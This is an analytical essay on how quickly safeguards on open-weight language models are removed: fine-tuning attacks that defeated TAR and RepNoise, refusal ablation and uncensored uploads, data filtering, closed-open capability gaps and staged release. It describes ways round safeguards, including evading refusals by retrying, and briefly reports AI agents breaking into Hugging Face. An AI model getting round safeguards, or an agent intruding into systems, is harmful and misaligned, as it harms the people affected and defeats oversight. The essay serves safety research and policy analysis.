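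These counts are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. Refusal ablation spread even though it isn't in TRL's index either, and libraries add few new methods of any kind. If 36 protective methods each had the 2.3% chance of being added that Pan found for general methods, there would be about a 43% chance that no library added any of them. The comparison is rough because several of the protective methods are older than the papers Pan studied.

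TRL and PEFT also contain many of the necessary parts. Developers can use DPO to teach refusals, and PEFT can handle the LoRA adapters that circuit breakers need. Developers would still have to write the rest of the training program.

The nearest thing to library support came in February 2026, when Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) released a free toolkit with their paper *TamperBench*. It includes seven protective methods, including TAR. If the toolkit counts as a library, TAR's library lag was at most about 18 months, similar to LoRA's. But it is mainly for researchers testing safeguards, so it is unlikely to attract many hobbyists.

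### Four months from claim to re-test

Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions avoid hazardous details but require related expertise. Guessing gives a score of 25%. Meta's unprotected Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 70.5% on biology. RMU reduced this to 31.2%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 64.9% on average. TAR reduced it to 28.1%, and the score after an attack was only 35.2%, averaged across 26 different attacks.

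TAR also damaged knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. On general questions, the protected models lost an average of 10.6 percentage points.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published on 10 December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise using the protected models that the inventors had released. They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR with the inventors' code, running each five times with different random seeds. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought the biology score back to about 45%. In the re-test, each attack reached more than 60% at least once, close to the unprotected model's score.

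The original figures fell within the range of the new results but didn't show the worst case. An attacker can try many times and keep the best result. If one attempt in five succeeds, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

RepNoise had a similar problem. Its developers had reported that their model refused more than 90% of harmful questions even after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their test involved no randomness, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues added randomness and ran the test five times. At two of the settings, the worst run produced a model about as harmful as the one without RepNoise. This finding also came less than a year after the original claim.

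Sometimes the safeguard failed without any tampering. TAR's first public model scored more than 45% on the biology test when Qi and colleagues asked the questions in an ordinary chat format. The TAR team found that biology texts had got into the data the model was supposed to retain, and released a corrected version in October 2024. That version passed the chat test but was hardly fit to release as a general assistant. It often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and solved only 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model.

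The TAR team also scaled back its claims. According to Qi and colleagues, the team first claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). In a later version of the preprint, the team claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

### The results in 2026

Hossain and colleagues ran a broader test on 21 open models. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had protected with methods including TAR and circuit breakers. For each of nine kinds of tampering, the team searched for the version that made a model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. They then graded each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model, protected or not.

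TAR reduced Llama 3's worst-case harm score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. CRL, a method based on circuit breakers, kept the general knowledge score at about 45% but reduced the worst-case harm score only to 0.87.

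The team then applied seven protective methods to three models each, and none held up against the full set of attacks. A few helped against a much weaker attack that used mostly harmless data. One of these, Booster, when carefully tuned, reduced a Qwen model's harm score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A safeguard like this might stop someone who makes little effort or weakens the model by accident.

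Inventors and outside testers often disagree in this way. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on protective methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in outside tests was several hundred steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats tamper-resistant training and unlearning as unsolved.

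Protective claims are also much harder to check than claims about removal. One working example shows that a removal method works, and a hobbyist can produce it in an evening. To show that a safeguard lasts, researchers would have to rule out every possible attack, but they can only test a sample. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend narrower claims, which they compare to the rating for a burglar-proof safe. That rating may certify only that the safe resists an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, could support such claims because it follows a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

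### What a model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology.

Their filter first searched each document for words that are common in such text. About 92% of documents contained too few of these words to need another check. In the more selective version, a small language model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. Because this second check covered so few documents, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every document with enough of these words, which was 8.4% of the main training set.

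On the harder form of the biology test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but they did no worse on tests of unrelated knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best post-training methods.

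The likely reason is that post-training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so a little more training can make the model use it again. In the same study, fine-tuning on harmless text quickly disabled circuit breakers but did not affect the filtered models.

A model trained on filtered data could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt contained the necessary information. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

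Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for attitudes. Other teams had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because helping with a weapon requires precise facts found in relatively few documents, whereas a model can be rude or obedient without learning any particular fact. So filtering can't replace refusal training. If someone removed the refusals from a filtered model, it would no longer decline to help with a biological weapon, but it would have little of the knowledge needed to do so.

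A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that a 10,000-step attack on a model of this size costs only about $200, and says nobody has rigorously studied how resistance changes in larger models. Good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, because the WMDP questions and training texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. Hossain and colleagues did not test safeguards that rely on a model's ignorance, so the only evidence for the 10,000-step result seems to be the inventors' own work.

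Some large developers were already filtering their data when *Deep Ignorance* came out, so these companies can't all have got the idea from that paper. O'Brien and colleagues list public statements by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, among others, but found that none explained precisely what the company had removed or how well the filtering had worked. This makes it impossible to date the adoption of filtering properly.

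### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot did give figures for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing the weights, it removed data related to cybersecurity from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which retells a Reuters report, the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a version without these measures scored 90.5%.

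The reduction looks smaller when compared with the previous model's score of 33%, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new model would have gained 57.5 points without the measures but gained 48 with them, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. However, the measures also doubled how often the model fails the test's tasks, from 9.5% to 19%.

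Moonshot's figures don't show how easily someone could train the missing skill back in. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company published a launch announcement, not a technical report, and concludes that the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the new model may still have whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking in main training, and the strong results from *Deep Ignorance* wouldn't apply.

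Hacking is probably harder to filter out than dangerous biology, because someone who can write and debug complex programs already has many of the skills needed to find flaws in them, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming.

### Who benefits from protection?

Hobbyists have almost no reason to use protective methods, however good the tutorials are. Applying TAR makes a model answer fewer questions, and often answer them less well, while anybody with bad intentions will download a different version. Removing a model's refusals gives the hobbyist a model that answers more questions.

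Developers have more reason to protect models than hobbyists do, but protection takes computing power and lowers quality, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. It also depends on many developers making the same choice. Suppose ten companies release equally capable models, and each has a 90% chance of using a safeguard that works. The chance that all ten do so is only 35%, and anyone who wants an unprotected model needs only one. Now suppose 100 hobbyists could remove the safeguards from a new model, and each has a 5% chance of doing it. The chance that at least one does, and can then share the result, is over 99%.

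These numbers are invented, and real developers don't decide independently. They copy each other, and a law could require all of them to act. So far there seems to be little such pressure. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that the leading developers of open models thoroughly test what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that existing liability law may already require developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, which could give them a stronger motive to act.

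Safety classifiers are a counterexample. They protect people, and companies have adopted them. *Open Technical Problems* describes content classifiers as a common defence for leading closed models. Meta has released several newer versions of Llama Guard, and Google and IBM have published their own classifiers.

A company that uses a classifier benefits from it directly. A bank, for example, doesn't want its chatbot to insult customers or explain how to launder money, and it controls the computer the chatbot runs on. It can add a classifier to almost any model without retraining, and adjust or remove the classifier if it blocks too much. This suggests that protective methods can spread well when they solve a problem for the people who have to install them. Classifiers don't help with open weights, because the person who would have to install the classifier may be the one it is meant to stop.

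Data filtering is a more serious counterexample. It brings a developer few customers and may put off some who want help with security work, yet several large companies say they do it. Its low overhead is probably part of the reason. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took little computing power and didn't measurably harm general knowledge, while TAR made models noticeably worse. Filtering also needs only a few adopters, since few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch.

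Moonshot also had outside reasons to act. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to growing concern about AI-assisted hacking. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before. The proposal came too late to have prompted the change in training, though the company may have expected it. A developer may accept a small loss of ability when it expects trouble from governments or the public.

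Some businesses might also want durable safeguards for their own benefit, because fine-tuning an open model on company documents can accidentally weaken its refusals. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning left the unprotected Llama 3 with an average harm score of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the version protected by CRL. The gain is modest, but it goes to the company that uses the method. If incentives are the main obstacle, people should adopt methods that prevent this kind of accident sooner than they adopt methods meant to stop attackers.

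## How long does a safeguard protect a model once its weights are public?

A safeguard usually protects a public model for a few days, and sometimes for only one. It can last for months if it is new when the developer releases the model and nobody yet knows how to remove it.

### Adding up three delays

Suppose researchers publish a new safeguard on day 0. Somebody finds a way to remove it after D days, and the removal method reaches ordinary users S days later, for instance through a tutorial. From then on, the safeguard protects each new model only for the turnaround time R, while people notice the release, apply the method, check the result and upload it.

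If a developer releases a model with this safeguard r days after the safeguard's publication, the protective window is

max(D + S − r, 0) + R

The first term is whatever remains of D + S when the model comes out, and it can't fall below zero.

In this example, D = 120 days and R = 5 are invented values, and S = 47 days is the tutorial lag for refusal ablation. The value of D is at least plausible, because outsiders took about four months to break TAR. D + S is 167 days.

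| Model's release | Left of the 167 days | Turnaround time | Protective window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 167 days | 5 days | 172 days |
| Day 150 | 17 days | 5 days | 22 days |
| Day 300 | 0 days | 5 days | 5 days |

Active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. The safeguard would protect the first model for that whole time, the second for about half of it and the third for about an eighth.

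The lag from paper to practice affects how long a safeguard protects a model only while the safeguard is new. If the tutorial had taken twice as long to appear, D + S would be 214 days, but the third model would still be protected for only five days.

Developers also take time to adopt a safeguard, which helps determine r. In this example, a developer who takes a year to adopt the safeguard gets five days of protection, the same as an old safeguard would give. To get more, the developer would have to release a protected model within 167 days of the safeguard's publication. TAR took about 18 months just to appear in a free toolkit for researchers.

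Skilled users don't have to wait for a tutorial, so for them S drops out and the three windows shrink to 125, 5 and 5 days. They can also upload their modified models, and then other users don't need the tutorial. The first dated upload made with refusal ablation came after nine days. With S = 9, the windows are 134, 5 and 5 days, which is probably more realistic for a popular model. The 47 days apply better to an obscure model that no skilled user has modified.

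### Where the formula fails

Existing removal methods often work against a new safeguard, contrary to the formula's assumption. Ordinary fine-tuning has weakened nearly every safeguard that developers add in post-training, and when that happens, D is zero from the start.

The formula also assumes that whoever finds a removal method publishes it. Someone who keeps it private can use it while everyone else believes the safeguard still works, so the formula gives the window of protection against the public and can badly overstate protection against a capable group. D also may not start on the day of publication, because outsiders need a protected model to experiment on. TAR's inventors released theirs, which made the re-test possible. A company that describes a safeguard but releases no weights may get a longer D without having a stronger safeguard.

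Adding R in full can count some work twice. If the model is already public when the removal method appears, hobbyists can start applying the method to it immediately, and the time until the first upload includes that work.

Safeguard removal is also a matter of degree. In Sokhansanj's test, modified models still refused about a fifth of unsafe requests, while 10a Labs mentions a commercial uncensored model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of the time. How long a safeguard lasts therefore depends on how much compliance counts as removal and which requests the tester uses.

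Removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable. An uncensored copy that is much worse at reasoning may be no more useful than an uncensored copy of last year's model, which people could already download. In that case, the safeguard remains effective in practice until somebody makes a better copy, so measuring only to the first upload underestimates how long it lasted.

The calculation is different for data filtering, because an attacker has to train the missing knowledge into each model. That makes R long, and a published method doesn't shorten it much unless someone shares the training data or the retrained model.

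Finally, a window can be zero because the safeguard never covered the dangerous request. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested two leading Chinese open models on hacking tasks and found that safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying it a few times.

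### Turnaround times in 2026

Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, a major release of 2026, on Friday 14 August at 15:00 UTC, according to the company blog Engenious. An uncensored version appeared on Saturday 15 August, and a repackaged copy for home computers on Sunday. If all the dates are in UTC, the uncensored version appeared between 9 and 33 hours after the original release.

Bloggers are more likely to write about fast cases than slow ones, so a one-day turnaround may be shorter than usual. An upload date also doesn't prove that the modification worked. No one seems to have published a series of turnaround times for the main open models of 2025 and 2026. To produce one, researchers would have to find the first modified copy of each model, even if it has since been deleted, and test whether it refused less than the original.

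In the earlier case of Llama 3, the first dated ablated version appeared 18 days after the model's release. That isn't a true turnaround time, because the removal method wasn't public for the first nine of those days.

Modifying the model is now a small part of R. The tool that automates ablation can finish in a few minutes, according to NPR. Moving the files may now take longer. A full-size copy of a model with 27 billion weights is about 54 GB, which takes six hours to upload at 20 megabits per second.

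Safeguards probably last longer on very large models. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights, or about 1.5 TB at two bytes each, and few hobbyists can load that into memory. But models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, so the models whose safeguards are removed soonest are probably the most widely used and the least capable. The longer protection on very large models works better against hobbyists than against anyone who can rent a cluster.

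### The head start of closed models

An uncensored model usually can't do much more than the open model it is based on. The most capable models are generally closed, so the time open models take to catch up is a separate delay before an uncensored model can match them.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, as measured by an index that combines many tests. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. This rule is lenient because it treats a small deficit as a tie. When they required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months.

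The gap between open and closed models may be longer than six months. Epoch AI warns that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests, and that closed laboratories sometimes keep their best models unreleased. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests could overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside companies to keep their questions private, and a faulty copy would make a model look worse than it is.

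AISI tested hacking ability in two ways. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. During most of 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months.

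The American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out but significantly behind the strongest closed US models. The newest estimate, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's list of its studies, *Open-weight models*, and concerns GLM-5.3, which had become the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index.

| Published | Source | What it compares | Gap |
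|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap can depend as much on the test as on the model. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites a CAISI finding that DeepSeek V4-Pro was eight months behind, whereas AISI found it five months behind on the short hacking tasks. A gap of four to eight months fits most of this evidence, but whether it is shrinking is less clear. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026, but AISI warns that they don't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

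People who depend on home computers wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from up to a year earlier.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and reaches an open one four months later. If the open model has a familiar safeguard and an uncensored version follows five days after release, that version is available after about 127 days, and the safeguard accounts for only 4% of that time. With a completely new safeguard and the 172-day window from the example, the total would be about 294 days, more than twice as long.

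This buffer lasts only while closed models lead, and they don't lead on everything. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in Z.ai's own evaluation, slightly above the best closed models.

### Leaving a margin for later improvements

When developers test a model before release, they measure what it can do at that time. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that this is not enough, because other people will keep improving the model after release.

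The survey expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raises a model's score as much as training it with five times the computing power would. For example, after researchers taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator and other tools, it beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing power. The extra training used about 0.1% as much computing power as Toolformer's original training. Most of the improvements in the survey had gains above 5.

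Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best improvements available, treating the result as a minimum, and applying protective measures before the model reaches a concerning level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the warning level as reached when it passed half the tasks.

A developer who monitors how customers use a model may need a smaller safety margin, because the developer can step in when someone makes the model more dangerous. Open-weight developers can't do that, so they need the largest margins.

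Nobody knows how large a margin should be, though. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from papers by other researchers, who had reasons to choose tests that made their own methods look good. Davidson and colleagues also couldn't say how much several improvements would add when combined. A margin large enough for every possible improvement could stop the release of almost any capable model, including many that would never have caused harm.

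Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. In its description of the new model, *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training and admits that the model's hacking ability developed faster than it expected. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone judging the release of GLM-5.2 would have needed to allow for its score more than doubling that soon.

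However, Z.ai achieved this with reinforcement learning on a scale that hobbyists can't afford. Open release gives the weights to other companies as well as amateurs, and a safety margin for what another company might do with them has to be much larger than one for what amateurs might do.

Developers' policies now mention safety margins for later improvements but often leave out the details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for how its policy accounts for these improvements. The policy referred to a "safety buffer" without saying which improvements the company had tried or how it had forecast others. The reviewers also noted that the problem is harder with reasoning models, because users can often make them more capable just by using more computing power on each answer.

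### Using the delay to prepare

The policy researcher Helen Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on the falling cost of any given ability. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching what last year's best model could do gets cheaper. A government can try to control who trains the best models, because training them takes enormous computing clusters. But it can't permanently keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone, because a model with that ability will eventually run on a good gaming graphics card.

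Toner therefore calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare. Her examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She also supports delaying open releases by months or years to lengthen the buffer, and improving forecasts so that preparation can start sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a related case for reducing the harm done by abilities that have already spread.

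Toner was answering a proposal for strict, indefinite controls on chips, model weights and what models may help with. She argues that such controls would have to become more and more invasive as the necessary hardware became more ordinary. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar point about the effort such controls require. Nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable partly because weapons depend on scarce enriched uranium, while AI has no equally durable bottleneck.

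The main reply is that defenders may be too slow to use the buffer. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. For example, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

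Toner accepts much of this, but she doubts that preparation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. The delay of four to eight months between closed and open models would then not apply, and the only delay would be the time people need to learn the technique. That would be almost no time for a method like QLoRA, which had software and a tutorial within about a day.

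AISI's study treats the gap as preparation time. In four to seven months, a hospital could install better software and train its staff, but it would struggle to replace old equipment or rebuild its network.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay a model's public release by giving it to defenders first. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and took 264 days to publish the full model, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). For Kimi K3, a Chinese open model from July 2026, the delay was 11 days.

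Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks of early access to GLM-5.3 while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after it published the weights.

Nobody outside the company can start removing a model's safeguards until its weights are released. If removing GLM-5.3's safeguards took five days after release, the two-week delay before release would have protected the model nearly three times as long as the safeguards did.

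Whether two weeks helps depends on what the partners do with it. Commey points out that a defender must finish installing protection before the public release, and before an attacker gets an equally capable model elsewhere. Suppose each of these takes a random time with a constant chance per day. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the private period lasts τ, the probability of success is

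μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^−(μ+λ)τ)

The fraction is the chance that the defender finishes before the attacker, and the second factor is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the public release. Suppose defenders need 30 days on average (an invented figure) and attackers need 1.05 years (the starting value in Commey's model). A defender then succeeds about 37% of the time with a 14-day delay and 89% with a 90-day delay. Further delay adds little, because even an unlimited one gives only 93%.

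The formula covers one typical defender and assumes that no partner leaks the model. It doesn't cover defenders whom the developer didn't select, who start on the day of the public release, at the same time as the attackers.

Some people think temporary delays are too weak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning may be right even though OpenAI competes with open models.

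The same article suggests the threat may be overstated, but the reassuring evidence is about Kimi K3, a weaker model than GLM-5.3. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 couldn't achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. In Z.ai's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. Epoch AI's Firefox results came later.

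The United States has not yet settled on official rules for open models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that a voluntary White House review of leading models did not yet seem to cover open ones, although Axios reported that the administration was considering ways to regulate them.

### Compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024, according to Commey, that people should judge an open model's risk against the substitutes already available. If anyone can download an equally capable uncensored model, releasing a new model with removable safeguards adds little danger. The researchers who published refusal ablation made a similar argument for publishing it.

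This argument is persuasive for most new open models, because they are no more capable than models that hobbyists have already uncensored. It is much weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of capability. The closest substitutes for that model are closed models, where a company can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

Repeatedly comparing new models with the best existing one can also mislead. If each release is 10% more capable than the last, each adds little, but after ten releases the total increase is about 159%. Someone also has to compare new models with a fixed starting point.

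Commey's main refinement is to consider who already has a substitute. A state agency may be able to steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains security software can't. With the starting values in Commey's model, if the developer withholds the weights, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of getting a substitute within a year and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate release gives everyone access, so it raises the attacker's chance by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50.

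Opportunistic attackers gain more from release than either of the other two groups, which weakens the apparent case for it. They have almost no other way to get such a model, so release raises their chance of getting one by nearly 100 percentage points. They are also the group most likely to be deterred by having to remove a safeguard themselves, but they no longer have to once someone uploads an uncensored version.

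Defenders can lack a substitute for open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open model, because the safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests, according to Axios. Those requests were about hacking, but Hugging Face had a legitimate reason to make them because it was under attack.

The probabilities in Commey's model come from assumed rates, and each of its four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, comes out best under some set of assumptions. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that developers should always release or always withhold. The most useful missing measurement is how long each group actually takes to find a substitute. For ordinary users, the obvious substitute to look for is an uncensored copy of a recent open model.
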